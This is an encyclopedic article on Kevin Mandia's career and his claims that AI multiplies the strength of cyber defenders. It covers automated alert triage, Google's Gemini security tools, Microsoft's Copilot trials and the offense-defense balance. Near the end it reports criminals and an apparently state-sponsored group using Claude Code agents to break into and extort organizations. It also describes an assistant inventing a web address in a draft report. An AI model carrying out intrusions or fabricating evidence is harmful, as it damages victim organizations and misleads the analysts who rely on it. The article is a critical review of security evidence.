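# Kevin Mandia on AI as a force multiplier for cyber defenders

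## Mandia's career and the automation of alert triage before generative AI (to 2022)

Kevin Mandia is an American security executive who founded Mandiant, a firm that companies and governments hire after hackers break into their networks. This work, called incident response, involves finding out how an intruder got in, removing them and repairing the damage. Mandia has also become a prominent advocate of artificial intelligence as a force multiplier for defenders, meaning something that lets the same number of people do much more work. His claims bear on the offense–defense balance, or whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier relative to the other. He made his first large bet on automation in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, to sort the warnings that security tools produce.

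### From the Pentagon to Armadin

Mandia began in computer security at the Pentagon in 1993, as a young Air Force officer. He recalled in January 2024, on The Decibel Podcast's *Kevin Mandia, Founder and CEO of Mandiant*, that he took the post because it was the last one open in that specialty, and that his early work was resetting passphrases and checking who had opened what on mainframes. In 1995 he saw the first intrusion he considered a serious threat, an operation from China against military systems. A year later he moved to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, where he mostly investigated Chinese and Russian espionage.

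After working at the security start-up Foundstone, Mandia founded Mandiant on 26 February 2004. The plan was to respond to every breach that mattered, see new attacks before anyone else did, and build software to stop them. Investigators recorded the traces from each case in a database, which became the firm's store of threat intelligence, or knowledge about attackers, their tools and their methods that is used to guide defense. By 2013 Mandiant had responded 141 times to attacks by a single unit of the Chinese army, and its public report on that unit made the firm famous.

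FireEye, a maker of security hardware, bought Mandiant in December 2013 for about $1 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Kevin Mandia*, a biography for a 2017 hearing. Mandia became FireEye's chief executive in June 2016. In 2021 the company sold its products business and took the name Mandiant, and in March 2022 Google agreed to buy it for about $5.4 billion (Google, 2022). Mandia ran Mandiant inside Google until 31 May 2024, when he moved to an advisory role, Cybersecurity Dive reported. That October he joined the board of Expel, which runs security monitoring for other companies; Axios' *Kevin Mandia joins cyber startup Expel's board* (2024) also identified him as a general partner at the investment firm Ballistic Ventures. An online profile, *Kevin Mandia*, lists him as chief executive of Armadin, which builds AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions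 toward a goal by themselves) to attack a client's systems and find weaknesses. He has had a commercial stake in security products throughout the time he has spoken about AI.

### What a security operations center does

A large organization usually has a security operations center (SOC), a team that watches its systems, investigates alerts and starts the response. Sensors issue these alerts when something looks suspicious. They include software on laptops and servers, monitors that compare network traffic with known attack patterns, and filters that log web requests. An analyst then performs alert triage, deciding which alerts deserve investigation. For each of those, someone reconstructs what happened on the machine and looks for the same traces elsewhere. If the intrusion is real, the team contains it, for example by cutting the machine off from the network or locking the stolen account,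 and incident response begins.

Triage takes time because an alert by itself contains little information. In Security Boulevard's *An Introduction to Integrated Reasoning* (2020), Tim Wenzlau of the start-up Respond Software went through the questions an analyst has to answer. The analyst first has to identify the machine. The alert often gives only a network address, and on a wireless network an address can pass to another machine within minutes, so by the time a person looks, it may belong to an unrelated laptop. The analyst also needs to know what the machine is for and who uses it, because an intrusion that threatens the business justifies waking the head of security, while an infected workstation needs only a ticket to wipe and reinstall it. Finally, the analyst has to find out who or what is at the other end, such as a customer, a partner or a web domain that someone registered last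 week. The answers are in separate databases, and most of the time the analyst concludes that nothing was wrong.

The volume of events makes all this unmanageable. When Wenzlau visited amazon.com and searched for one product, a web filter recorded over 900 events and contact with more than 200 domains from just two clicks. A single malicious domain among them would be enough to compromise the machine.

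In late November 2020, FireEye received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such registrations are common whenever a popular phone comes out, Mandia told two House committees in his *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021). Staff investigated anyway and found that the employee had not registered a new phone. More than 100 people then worked nearly around the clock for several weeks and traced the break-in to a tampered update of SolarWinds Orion, a business software product. The intruders had accessed the tools of FireEye's red team, which attacks organizations with their permission to find weaknesses. None of those tools contained a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available.

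The dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before being detected, was long. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network* reports that Mandia told the Senate the attackers had been there for "several months", often active for only a few hours and then silent for a week. So the alert that led to their detection looked routine, and any earlier alerts they set off had not exposed them.

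### The arithmetic of a filter

In a hypothetical SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day, analysts who spend 5 minutes on each would need 833 hours a day, or about 104 eight-hour shifts. If a filter passed only 1% of the alerts to the analysts, the remaining 100 would take a little over eight hours, or about one shift.

The harm from filtering depends on which alerts the filter discards. If 10 of the 10,000 alerts are real, each from a separate attack, and the filter keeps 90% of the real ones, nine reach the analyst, mixed in with 91 false alarms. The filter discards the tenth, so the organization misses one attack a day and won't find out unless someone reads the discarded alerts.

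A filter that loses some attacks can still catch far more than an overloaded team working without one. Twenty analysts without a filter can read 1,920 alerts in a shift. If they picked alerts at random, they would catch about two of the ten attacks. Real teams pick better because they start with the alerts their tools mark as severe, but they would probably leave an alert about a new phone until last.

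Whether it does depends on recall, the share of real attacks that the filter keeps, which is 90% in the example. Precision, the share of passed alerts that are real, is 9%. Neither can be calculated from the 99% reduction in volume alone. A filter that discarded 99% of the alerts at random would save the same number of shifts but lose, on average, 9.9 of the 10 attacks.

### The purchase of Respond Software

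On 18 November 2020, days before the second-phone alert, FireEye completed its purchase of Respond Software for about $186 million in cash and stock. Respond's product, the Respond Analyst, automated triage. The start-up had 43 employees and more than 150 customers, according to CRN's *FireEye Buys Cybersecurity Automation Firm Respond Software For $186M*.

Respond Software's white paper *The Respond Analyst* (2020) describes the procedure. The software took in every event from a customer's sensors, including those the sensors had not marked as important. It matched each network address to the machine that held it at the time. It looked up whether the machine or account was on the customer's critical list, what kind of server it was and which known vulnerabilities it had, and it checked outside addresses against threat intelligence. It also compared the event with past activity, checking,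 for instance, whether the two systems had communicated before or whether the same malware was turning up on several machines. It used this information to estimate how likely the activity was to be malicious and worth acting on, and either escalated the case or ignored it. It ranked escalated cases by that likelihood, by how far the attack had progressed, and by the number and importance of the machines involved. If a case matched an open incident, the software added it to that incident.

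Mike Armistead, Respond's co-founder, told eWEEK that the core of the company's engine was closer to an expert system, in which specialists build their reasoning into the program from the start, than to traditional machine learning (*Respond Software Launches Analyst Platform to Help Security Staff*). It used a Bayesian belief network, a mathematical model of how the probabilities of different variables depend on one another.

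As an invented example, suppose 10 alerts in 10,000 are real, so the odds that any given alert is real start at 1 to 999. If the machine has contacted a week-old domain, and such domains are 20 times as common in real attacks as in false alarms, the odds rise to 20 to 999, or about 2%. If it also contacts that domain at regular intervals, a pattern 10 times as common in real attacks, the probability rises to about 17%. A match on a threat-intelligence list, 15 times as common in real attacks, raises it to 75%. No single clue is enough, which is why simple rules do badly at this. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the clues are independent, but a belief network can also represent clues that are not. In practice, experts supplied the starting figures, and feedback from use adjusted them.

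Respond claimed that the product could do the work of 26 full-time analysts, assuming that one analyst handles 75 events an hour. That is 48 seconds per event, compared with the five minutes assumed above, and at that pace 10,000 alerts would fill about 17 shifts. Armistead said that the product was not meant to replace people and that it suited high-volume data with few real attacks in it. SecurityWeek reported that the company also spoke of a "self-driving SOC". This resembles what people now call autonomous defense, in which systems detect an attack and act against it without waiting for a person's approval.

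The Respond Analyst only recommended containment, so a person had to approve any action on the cases it escalated, an arrangement known as keeping a human in the loop. It ignored nearly all cases, and those decisions stood unless someone went back to check them.

In the announcement by FireEye (2020), Mandia said, "Respond's cloud-based machine learning productizes our expertise", and added that this would deliver faster outcomes and protect more customers. The quotation was prepared for a press release, but it fits what he has said more freely elsewhere. On The Decibel Podcast, he called great software "nothing but the automation of great human process". At Foundstone, he had watched colleagues write a tool whenever an investigation needed one. This led him to a method in which experts solve a problem by hand for a paying client, then tell the engineers what they did so the engineers can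 automate it. The aim was to give organizations that couldn't hire such experts some of the benefit.

FireEye's corporate claims were bolder than Mandia's. The release described triage with a depth and consistency "unmatched by human analysis", but reported no comparison with human analysts. CRN reported that Phil Montgomery, a FireEye marketing executive, likened the engine to a "machine-based Mandiant Analyst" for Level 1 work, the first tier of a SOC.

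The SolarWinds attack exposed a weakness in Mandia's version within days. Expertise that a company turns into a product comes from past cases, but the intruders at FireEye combined techniques that, as Mandia testified, neither the company nor its partners had seen before. They also used methods designed to defeat security tools, and triage software can sort only the alerts that sensors raise. FireEye's catalog of 17 years of evidence did help its staff recognize the marks of a foreign intelligence service early in the investigation. But the staff were already suspicious by then, and the product was meant to alert them in the first place.

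### Fifty-two billion alerts

By April 2021, the Respond Analyst had been renamed Mandiant Automated Defense. FireEye's *Mandiant Advantage Expands SaaS platform with New Mandiant Automated Defense Module* (2021) reports that the product cut more than 52 billion customer alerts to fewer than 700 investigations that February, which works out to more than 74 million alerts per investigation.

This figure measures only how much the software filtered out. FireEye did not say how many of the 700 investigations uncovered a real attack, or how many attacks were among the alerts the software discarded, so the filter could have missed nothing or most of what mattered. A good part of the 52 billion was also probably material that no analyst would ever have opened, because Respond's software took in raw events such as web-filter logs, and two clicks on a shopping site can produce 900 of those.

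*Fortune 500 Company*, a customer study by the vendor Respond Software, came closer to a test. It describes a client whose analysts had been spending 30–40% of their time on inaccurate escalations. With the Respond Analyst, which processed about 242 million alerts a month there, more than 92% of escalations were accurate. If that figure is right, the product did save labor. But the figure again measures only precision, and a filter can achieve high precision by escalating only the most blatant attacks.

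Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing about attacks that nobody noticed. Reading a sample of the discarded alerts helps little when real attacks are so rare. In the example above, a random 100 of the 9,900 discarded alerts would have about a 1% chance of including the lost attack. It is better to have a red team stage known attacks and count how many the filter keeps. FireEye was well placed to do this because it had its own red team and had bought Verodin, whose software tests whether security controls work, for $250 million in 2019. The release announcing the 52 billion figure did not include results from such a test.

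Forrester's *Revenge Of The SaaS*, a commentary on the $1.2 billion sale of FireEye's products business in 2021, credited FireEye with seeing early where markets were heading. It gave as examples the purchases of Respond and of Invotas, an early maker of software for automating security responses, but said that in these cases FireEye's products "never became must-haves". That judgment came early for Respond, less than a year after the purchase, and its engine stayed with the Mandiant side of the business, which Forrester expected to do well. Modest sales also don't prove that the filter was poor, because customers could see the attacks it missed no better than FireEye could.

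## AI as an assistant to analysts at Google (2022–2024)

Google completed its purchase of Mandiant in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For the Respond Analyst, specialists had written down their reasoning in advance as probabilities. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, let analysts use expert knowledge less formally, by asking a question in plain English and getting an answer in prose. Google's first security products built on these models did less than the Respond Analyst. They helped a person investigate an alert but left the verdict to that person.

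### Sec-PaLM 2 and Gemini

In April 2023, at the RSA Conference, a large annual security trade show, Google announced Sec-PaLM, a language model it had fine-tuned (trained further) for security work. Potti (2023) wrote in *Supercharging security with generative AI* that Mandiant contributed intelligence on vulnerabilities, malware and threat indicators, as well as profiles of how particular attackers behave. By June the model was Sec-PaLM 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud announces new security services and partners* (2023).

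At launch, customers could try only one of the products built on it, a feature of Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal that explains what a suspicious script does. Potti also claimed that the new tools could quickly turn IT generalists into first-tier SOC operators. In his quotation in the press release from Google Cloud (2023), Mandia said that the fight against persistent adversaries "requires a united defense" and praised the company's partners, but did not mention AI.

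A year later, Google had moved these features to Gemini, its general family of models. Potti (2024), in *Make Google part of your security team anywhere you operate*, described two of the products. Gemini in Security Operations worked inside Chronicle, the platform where Google's customers search their security logs. Gemini in Threat Intelligence used Mandiant's research to answer questions. For such features, Google used SecLM, a system that combined several models with retrieval, which looks up relevant documents so that answers could draw on them as well as on what the models had learned in training.

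### What the assistant does with a case

Suppose an alert shows that a laptop in the finance department has contacted a web domain registered last week. The analyst may first want to know whether anyone has linked the domain to an attacker. Gemini in Threat Intelligence searches Mandiant's collection of reports and returns a written summary. Google Cloud advertised that these summaries draw on more than a decade of reports and take seconds to produce. The analyst still has to judge whether those reports describe the same attacker or only a similar one.

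Next, the analyst needs to find out whether other machines contacted the domain. Log platforms have their own query languages, which newcomers take time to learn. Here the analyst types the question in English, Gemini turns it into a query, and the platform returns the matching events. A faulty query can return nothing even if other machines did contact the domain, so the analyst should read the query before trusting the result. That takes some of the knowledge of the query language that the feature is supposed to make unnecessary.

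Gemini summarizes a case from the material the platform has collected on it. The analyst decides whether the summary is right and whether it omits anything important. Gemini can also recommend next steps based on the state of the investigation. It can run a further search itself or write a rule to detect the same activity in future, but the security team decides whether to isolate the laptop.

### The WannaCry demonstration

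Google publicized malware analysis more than any other task. WannaCry, which spread around the world in May 2017, was ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. Before doing any damage, it tried to contact a web domain with a long nonsense name and stopped if the domain responded. A researcher halted most of the outbreak by registering the domain, and the check became known as the kill switch.

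In spring 2024 Google gave the program to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Malware usually arrives as machine code, so someone must first run it through a decompiler, which reconstructs an approximation of the source code. Ciudad (2024) reported that the input came from two files, of 268 and 231 kilobytes, and amounted to more than 280,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens, so nobody had to split the code. Venables (2024), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, described a simple prompt that asked whether the file was malicious and requested a list of its activities and of the traces it would leave on an infected machine. The model answered in 34 seconds and identified the kill switch.

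Google's Eric Doerr recalled that this had taken seven hours in 2017, according to VentureBeat. That would make the model about 740 times faster, but the two jobs were different because nobody in 2017 knew there was a kill switch to find, and the model's 34 seconds don't include decompiling. By 2024, many articles about WannaCry had also named the domain. A model trained on them could have recognized the malware and recalled the domain, so we can't tell from a correct answer whether it analyzed the code.

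Google responded to this in VirusTotal's *Analyzing Malware in Binaries and Executables with AI* (2024), arguing that the reports did not depend on what the model had learned in training, because it had also analyzed entirely new malware. Venables mentioned a file that the model judged correctly when no scanner on VirusTotal was flagging it. This is better evidence than WannaCry, since the model probably had nothing to recall. But a few files that Google picked are not enough to establish an error rate. Measuring one requires running the model on many unfamiliar files, including harmless ones, and counting both the malware it misses and the harmless files it flags.

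WannaCry was also easier to analyze because the domain appeared in its code as plain text. Malware authors often disguise such details, and Google Cloud later acknowledged that "the true challenge often begins once the code is exposed". In a follow-up test, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash took just under a minute on the slowest file, which used encryption to hide parts of itself. Google Cloud estimated that a person would need several hours. The WannaCry demonstration showed that a model could read a complete real program in one pass and explain it in readable prose, which was new in 2024, but not how often an analyst could rely on the explanation.

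Experience since then has supported Google's claims about speed. In March 2026 a previously sceptical malware analyst at the antivirus company G DATA (2026) described being "beaten by AI" at unpacking a sample after spending half an hour on it by hand. The analyst also warned that a malware report with factual errors is useless and can do harm.

### Mandia's "sidecar"

Mandia was more cautious about AI than Google's marketing was. In TechRadar's *Mandiant CEO*, an interview from around the time of Google's April 2024 conference, he called AI "just another tool in the toolbox" that good and bad people alike would use. He said companies would always need security staff and that AI was "the sidecar to that for now". He was most emphatic about AI's benefit to beginners, saying it could make someone with six months in security "way faster and smarter".

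Mandia gave the reason later in 2024 in a CRN interview, *Kevin Mandia On GenAI Threats, Joining Up With MDR Vendor Expel*, where he also said that generative AI would help defenders more than attackers. He had spent two years at the Pentagon paging through log files, and when something looked interesting he had nowhere to take it. With AI, he said, a newcomer would learn why an event deserved attention.

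Mandia did not want AI to replace analysts. He told TechRadar that organizations were "not ready to risk transfer to the machines just yet" and that security was too important to remove a "gating factor" without knowing that its replacement worked. That condition is sensible and testable, but his own company had not obviously met it, since Mandiant Automated Defense was already discarding alerts that no person had read. By saying "yet" and "for now", he also left room for his later call for autonomy.

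In May 2024, weeks before he stepped down, Mandia discussed AI on stage at the RSA Conference with Phil Venables, Google Cloud's chief information security officer. The published account is Venables's summary in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Venables, 2024). It reports that Mandiant was using AI for threat intelligence, for writing reports and to speed up investigations, while stressing human oversight and transparency in AI-driven decisions. Venables credited Mandia by name with the point that AI will not replace all security jobs, because no single model suits everyone and each organization has to control its own models and their biases. The summary gives no figures for time saved or errors made, and Venables worked for the company selling the tools.

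### Who called AI a force multiplier

The phrase "force multiplier" came from an industry analyst. TechTarget's *Google and Mandiant flex cybersecurity muscle at mWISE* gave the analyst's main impressions of Mandiant's September 2023 conference, including that "the two companies see generative AI as a force multiplier". It quoted Mandia on China and other attackers but not on AI as a force multiplier.

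There is no sign that Mandia himself used the phrase "force multiplier". It does not appear in his interviews with TechRadar and CRN, or in SiliconANGLE's report of his conversation at the 2023 conference, *Navigating the cybersecurity maze* (2023). He came closest in written answers for CRN's *Mandiant CEO On Biggest AI, Security And Google Investments*, where he said that organizations must learn to get "maximum protection with less resources" and that AI combined with threat intelligence could help. His former colleagues did adopt the phrase. Jurgen Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, wrote that AI "can become a powerful force multiplier for security operations" (Kutscher (2026), in *New Mandiant AI security report*).

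The TechTarget analyst liked the idea but thought buyers had reason to doubt it. Security teams had already heard similar promises about machine learning, "cognitive computing", software that learns users' normal behavior, and platforms that combine alerts from many sensors. In the analyst's view, none lived up to the immediate hype. The analyst advised Google and Mandiant to publicize how they used generative AI internally, for example to reverse-engineer malware. The WannaCry test and Venables's list of uses provided some of that information, but neither measured whether analysts did better work. The analyst's employer, which discloses business relationships with technology vendors, had not measured this either.

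### Trials of an assistant

Microsoft did measure it, for a competing product called Copilot for Security. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested 149 novices with basic IT skills and then 147 professionals who worked for large companies through a staffing agency. A random half of each group received Copilot. Everyone investigated a staged ransomware infection and a staged email fraud in Microsoft's security console. Microsoft ran the trial and paid the participants.

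The tasks resembled those of Google's assistants. To compare speeds fairly, Edelman and colleagues estimated how long people without Copilot would have needed to reach the accuracy of those who had it.

| Task | Professionals: time saved | Professionals: change in score | Novices: time saved | Novices: change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing an incident | 46% | +49% (key facts) | 29%* | +80% (key facts) |
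| Analyzing scripts | 10%* | +12% | 22% | +34% |
| Answering questions from an incident report | 21% | −1%* | 17% | +25% |
| Choosing a response | −26% (slower) | +1%* | 19%* | +43% |
| Overall (scores exclude summaries) | 23% | +7% | 26% | +35% |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

These results support Mandia's claim about beginners. Novices with Copilot averaged 9.67 points out of 15 on the multiple-choice questions, slightly more than professionals without it, who averaged 9.07. But the professionals had to work without their usual tools, and Edelman and colleagues pointed out that the tasks closely matched what Copilot can do. In a real SOC, much of the skill is working out which question to ask. With Copilot, professionals took longer to choose a response, probably because that task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

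The large gains on summaries need more caution. A language model graded the summaries by counting how many of 15 key facts each contained. Edelman and colleagues did not ask it to look for unsupported claims, so a summary lost no content points for an invented detail. This matters because Kramer and colleagues, in a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, found that fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a language model were more readable and consistent, and could take less effort.

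The trial also gives reason to doubt users' estimates of the time they saved. Novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it finished only five minutes later. Part of the gap may be because many in the group without Copilot gave up early. Google claimed a larger saving for its product than any in the table. In May 2024, Google Cloud said Gemini could reduce the time analysts spend on searches and on triaging complex cases "by approximately sevenfold", which would be a saving of about 86%.

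### Live security operations centers

Results from a staged trial may not carry over to ordinary work. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), another Microsoft study, used records of 95,522 incidents from live SOCs between March and August 2024. It matched 89 organizations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not, and compared how incident resolution times changed in each group. Adopters saw no gain in the first month and a 13% reduction in resolution time in the second, which could have been chance. From the third month on, they resolved incidents 30% faster than the comparison group, a result that barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

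Bono and colleagues did not claim that Copilot caused the whole difference. An organization that buys Copilot may have received a bigger budget and hired analysts at the same time, and organizations with the most to gain are the most likely to buy it. The study also measured only how quickly analysts closed incidents, so an analyst who quickly but wrongly dismissed a real attack would improve the average.

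Independent evidence is more limited. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, describes a ten-month study at one organization in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, or about seven per analyst per month. The most common use was understanding or writing commands (31%), followed by writing and editing text (22%). Some analysts used it steadily, but 41% of the conversations were one-offs.

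*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of an assistant in daily use. Two researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC and built the Companion, an assistant that gathers evidence on an alert and drafts the report. It could read the SOC's systems but not change them. Over three months, six analysts used it on 108 tickets, and three of them accounted for 100 of those. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work.

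Banstola and colleagues estimate the time saved at 30–50% for those three. The estimate is uncertain because it compares recorded times with the analysts' memories of how long tickets took by hand, and Microsoft's novices had shown that such impressions can be unreliable. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, against a remembered 15. Another took 20.6 minutes, which is no clear improvement on the 8 minutes this analyst had quoted for a routine ticket or the 20 to 30 for a complex one. On the other hand, the recorded times include interruptions, and the Companion ran on a small model on a single machine in the SOC, far weaker than the best models of 2026.

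### Who makes the judgment

The university study is more informative about what analysts accept from an assistant. Analysts used at least part of the Companion's text in 91% of their reports, but agreed with its verdict in 67% of cases. They closed 26 of the 40 alerts it labeled uncertain as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 concerned the same service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such a connection looks suspicious in isolation, but university students often set them up. The analysts knew this, and the Companion had no way to look it up. Mandia had touched on the same difficulty when he spoke to TechRadar about what counts as normal behavior in a business.

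Analysts hardly used the Companion until it began attaching screenshots of the sources it had consulted, which let them check a claim without repeating the search. In one draft, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it came from. To reduce the risk of missed errors, the SOC's managers gave access only to experienced analysts. All had worked there for at least six months, so Mandia's recruit with half a year's experience would barely have qualified. Beginners are the least able to tell when an assistant is wrong, although Microsoft's trial found that they gain the most from one.

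Practitioners share this concern. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people in a range of SOC roles. Most of them valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting and summarizing threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. Over-reliance was a central worry.

A third Microsoft study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), measured over-reliance. In it, 167 outside analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked unaided. Another saw an AI agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order without knowing that AI was involved. In the main comparison, assisted analysts reviewed only the emails that the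 agent had flagged, and they found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the unaided group. That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the sample. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the advantage fell to 3.1 times.

In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from analysts not having to review emails the agent had cleared. About 17% came from showing analysts the agent's verdicts and explanations, so most of the benefit came from automated triage rather than assistance.

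To test how analysts handle the agent's mistakes, Bono attached a plausible but false all-clear to malicious emails. Analysts who saw the all-clear missed 46% of these emails, while unaided analysts missed 17%. Analysts using the agent did not defer to it in the same way when it wrongly labeled an email malicious.

Bono concluded that people should not review the emails an agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with the agent and the review takes time. The figures could also support keeping the review. If 100 emails are malicious and the agent clears 20 of them, the error rate Bono assumed, all 20 get through when nobody checks. Analysts who can see the agent's verdicts would still catch about 11 of the 20, and analysts who can't see the verdicts would catch about 17. The real numbers would probably be lower, because an email the agent misses may well look harmless to a person too.

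## Whether AI favors attackers or defenders: Mandia's answers from 2023 to 2026

Attackers can use the same models to speed up their own work, so faster analysts don't necessarily make an organization safer. Mandia's view of who gains more changed between 2023 and 2026. He first stressed how well defenders know their own networks, but by March 2026 he expected attackers to have the advantage for a year or two.

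### What defenders know (2023)

In his keynote at the RSA Conference in April 2023, Mandia described an advantage for defenders that did not depend on AI. Cybersecurity Dive quoted him telling them that they "should know more" about their business and systems than any attacker does. An organization that knows what its normal activity looks like can notice an intruder sooner. Mandia went further in a column based on the keynote, *Want to respond better to the evolving threat landscape?* (2023), writing that organizations do know more about the layout and weaknesses of their own networks than attackers do.

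"Should" was the more accurate version. FireEye was a security company, and intruders had still spent months in its network in 2020.

Mandia also argued that defense was improving. In Mandiant's cases, the median dwell time, or how long an intrusion went undetected, had fallen from 24 days in 2020 to 21 in 2021 and 16 in 2022. But victims were discovering a smaller share of intrusions themselves. Outsiders told them about the breach in 63% of the 2022 cases, up from 47% a year earlier.

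### "Going to help the defender more" (2024)

In his 2024 interview with CRN, Mandia applied the same idea to generative AI, saying it was "going to help the defender more" because defenders can scale internally, have access to their own data and could train newcomers faster. As an example of slow training, he cited his two years with the Pentagon's log files. Microsoft's Copilot trials support his point about training, at least for staged tasks.

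The argument that data gives defenders an advantage was common at the time. Attackers and defenders can use the same language models, but before a break-in only the defender can give a model the organization's logs and settings. IT Brew's *RSA 2024* (2024) quoted Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud as saying that whoever has more data wins in the long term. The security technologist Bruce Schneier also expected AI to help defense more in the near term, but said he had "no idea" about the long term.

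Google had made a broader case that February in *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), which described a "defender's dilemma": attackers can choose among many targets and need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. Most organizations have no security staff, large ones have more alerts than they can handle, and attackers can keep a flaw secret for years. Google argued that AI was the best opportunity to reverse this imbalance because it could help every organization defend itself competently.

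The evidence for this was thin. Google reported that AI had improved VirusTotal's detection of malicious scripts by up to 70%, but that is the best case, and better scanning does little for a company with nobody to act on the results. Google also conceded that success was not assured. It wanted defenders to pool their data so their models would be better than attackers' models.

Mandia's claim was narrower than Google's, since AI can help defenders more than attackers and still leave defenders behind. In the same interview, he said that attackers had "unlimited shots on goal" because some countries shelter them. He also said it was almost impossible to know when an attacker was using AI. This weakens his comparison, because he could see defenders benefit from AI but had no good way to tell how much it helped attackers.

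### The count of zero-days

Mandia did mention one possible sign that AI was helping attackers, a rise in zero-days. "We found 105 last year," he said, compared with 10 to 20 a year in the past. He added that nobody knew whether AI was part of the reason.

Google initially counted 97 zero-days exploited in the wild in 2023, including 29 discovered by its own teams, Mandiant among them (Stone and Sadowski, 2024, *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*). It later raised the total to 98 (Paganini, 2025, *Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracked 75 actively exploited zero-day flaws*) and then to 100. Mandia's figure was slightly high. He may have been thinking of 2021, for which Google counted 106.

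His "10 to 20" is a fair average. *Zero Tolerance* (Sadowski, 2022) counted just over 200 zero-days from 2012 to 2021. Eighty were in 2021, which leaves about 14 a year for the earlier years.

That also means the big jump came in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Sadowski suggested that the causes included more software, a larger market for exploits (working methods of attacking a flaw) and better detection. Google attributed the rise to better detection and disclosure, according to The Record's *Google, Mandiant say zero-day numbers reached all-time highs in 2021* (2022). The numbers didn't climb afterward, either. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 78 zero-days in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and saw a trend toward stabilization. So the counts don't suggest that AI was producing a wave of zero-days before 2026, although they include only those that somebody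 detected.

### The forecast of an attack by AI agents (2025)

In spring 2025 Mandia predicted that an attack using AI agents was about a year away. He told Axios that it would probably come from criminals, that the first attempts would be "a bit sloppy", and that states such as China would take their time. He expected the attackers to use "some model that's somewhere out there that's less controlled" rather than one from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose safeguards he considered good. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos was less worried, saying in Axios' *Mandiant founder warns of AI-powered cyberattacks* that criminals might already have the ability but had little reason to use it while simpler theft paid so well.

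The attack came sooner than Mandia predicted. *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published in November, describes a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September, the group used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work.

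Mandia was right that criminals would come first, but they took less than the year he estimated. He was also wrong about the model. The state-sponsored group followed the criminals within months.

His warning that the use of AI might go unseen still matters. Anthropic could describe these cases because it could see how people used its service. An investigator in the victim's network sees the commands but may not be able to tell whether a person or a model chose them. If attackers run a model on their own computers, no AI company can report them. The known cases will therefore mostly involve commercial models, even if attackers use others just as often.

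The same problem affects reassuring statements from Mandiant. In April 2025 its chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, said that AI helped defenders more than attackers. In ITPro's *Foreign AI model launches may have improved trust in US AI developers*, he based this on more than a thousand incidents a year, in which AI had not "meaningfully enabled" a break-in. If AI use is as hard to see as Mandia says, some of those cases could have involved it. Carmakal's finding still suggests that investigators were not seeing attacks that only AI could explain.

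### "A perfect storm for offense" (2026)

In March 2026 Mandia, by then running Armadin, forecast "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". He argued in CyberScoop's *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (2026) that one attacker has long been able to create work for millions of defenders. When somebody finds a flaw in a popular program, every organization that uses it has to respond. In his view, AI agents let attackers do this faster and more often. Drawing on interviews with Mandia and two other executives, CyberScoop also reported that AI finds flaws far faster than people can fix them.

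Speed alone does not favor attackers, however. In a hypothetical example, a software maker and attackers learn of a flaw in its product on the same day. The attackers need 7 days to prepare an attack. The maker needs 5 days to write a fix, and customers need another 20 to test and install it, so customers are exposed for 18 days. If AI makes every step ten times faster, the exposure falls to 1.8 days. If AI speeds up the attack and the writing of the fix but not the testing and installation, the exposure rises to 19.8 days.

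The increase is small in this example because installation was already the slowest step. The number of flaws is a larger danger, since ten times as many would mean ten times as many periods of exposure. The argument therefore depends on whether defenders can shorten testing, approval and downtime, and on how many of the new flaws attackers can exploit.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several technology companies, agreed with Mandia about the near term. He told CyberScoop that the discovery of flaws had "gone exponential" but that turning them into working attacks had not yet, though it might in six months or a year. By July, Francis deSouza (2026) had reported in *How AI leverages deep context as the defender's advantage* that Google had documented the first known zero-day exploit built entirely with AI. Google got the flaw fixed before the attackers could launch their campaign.

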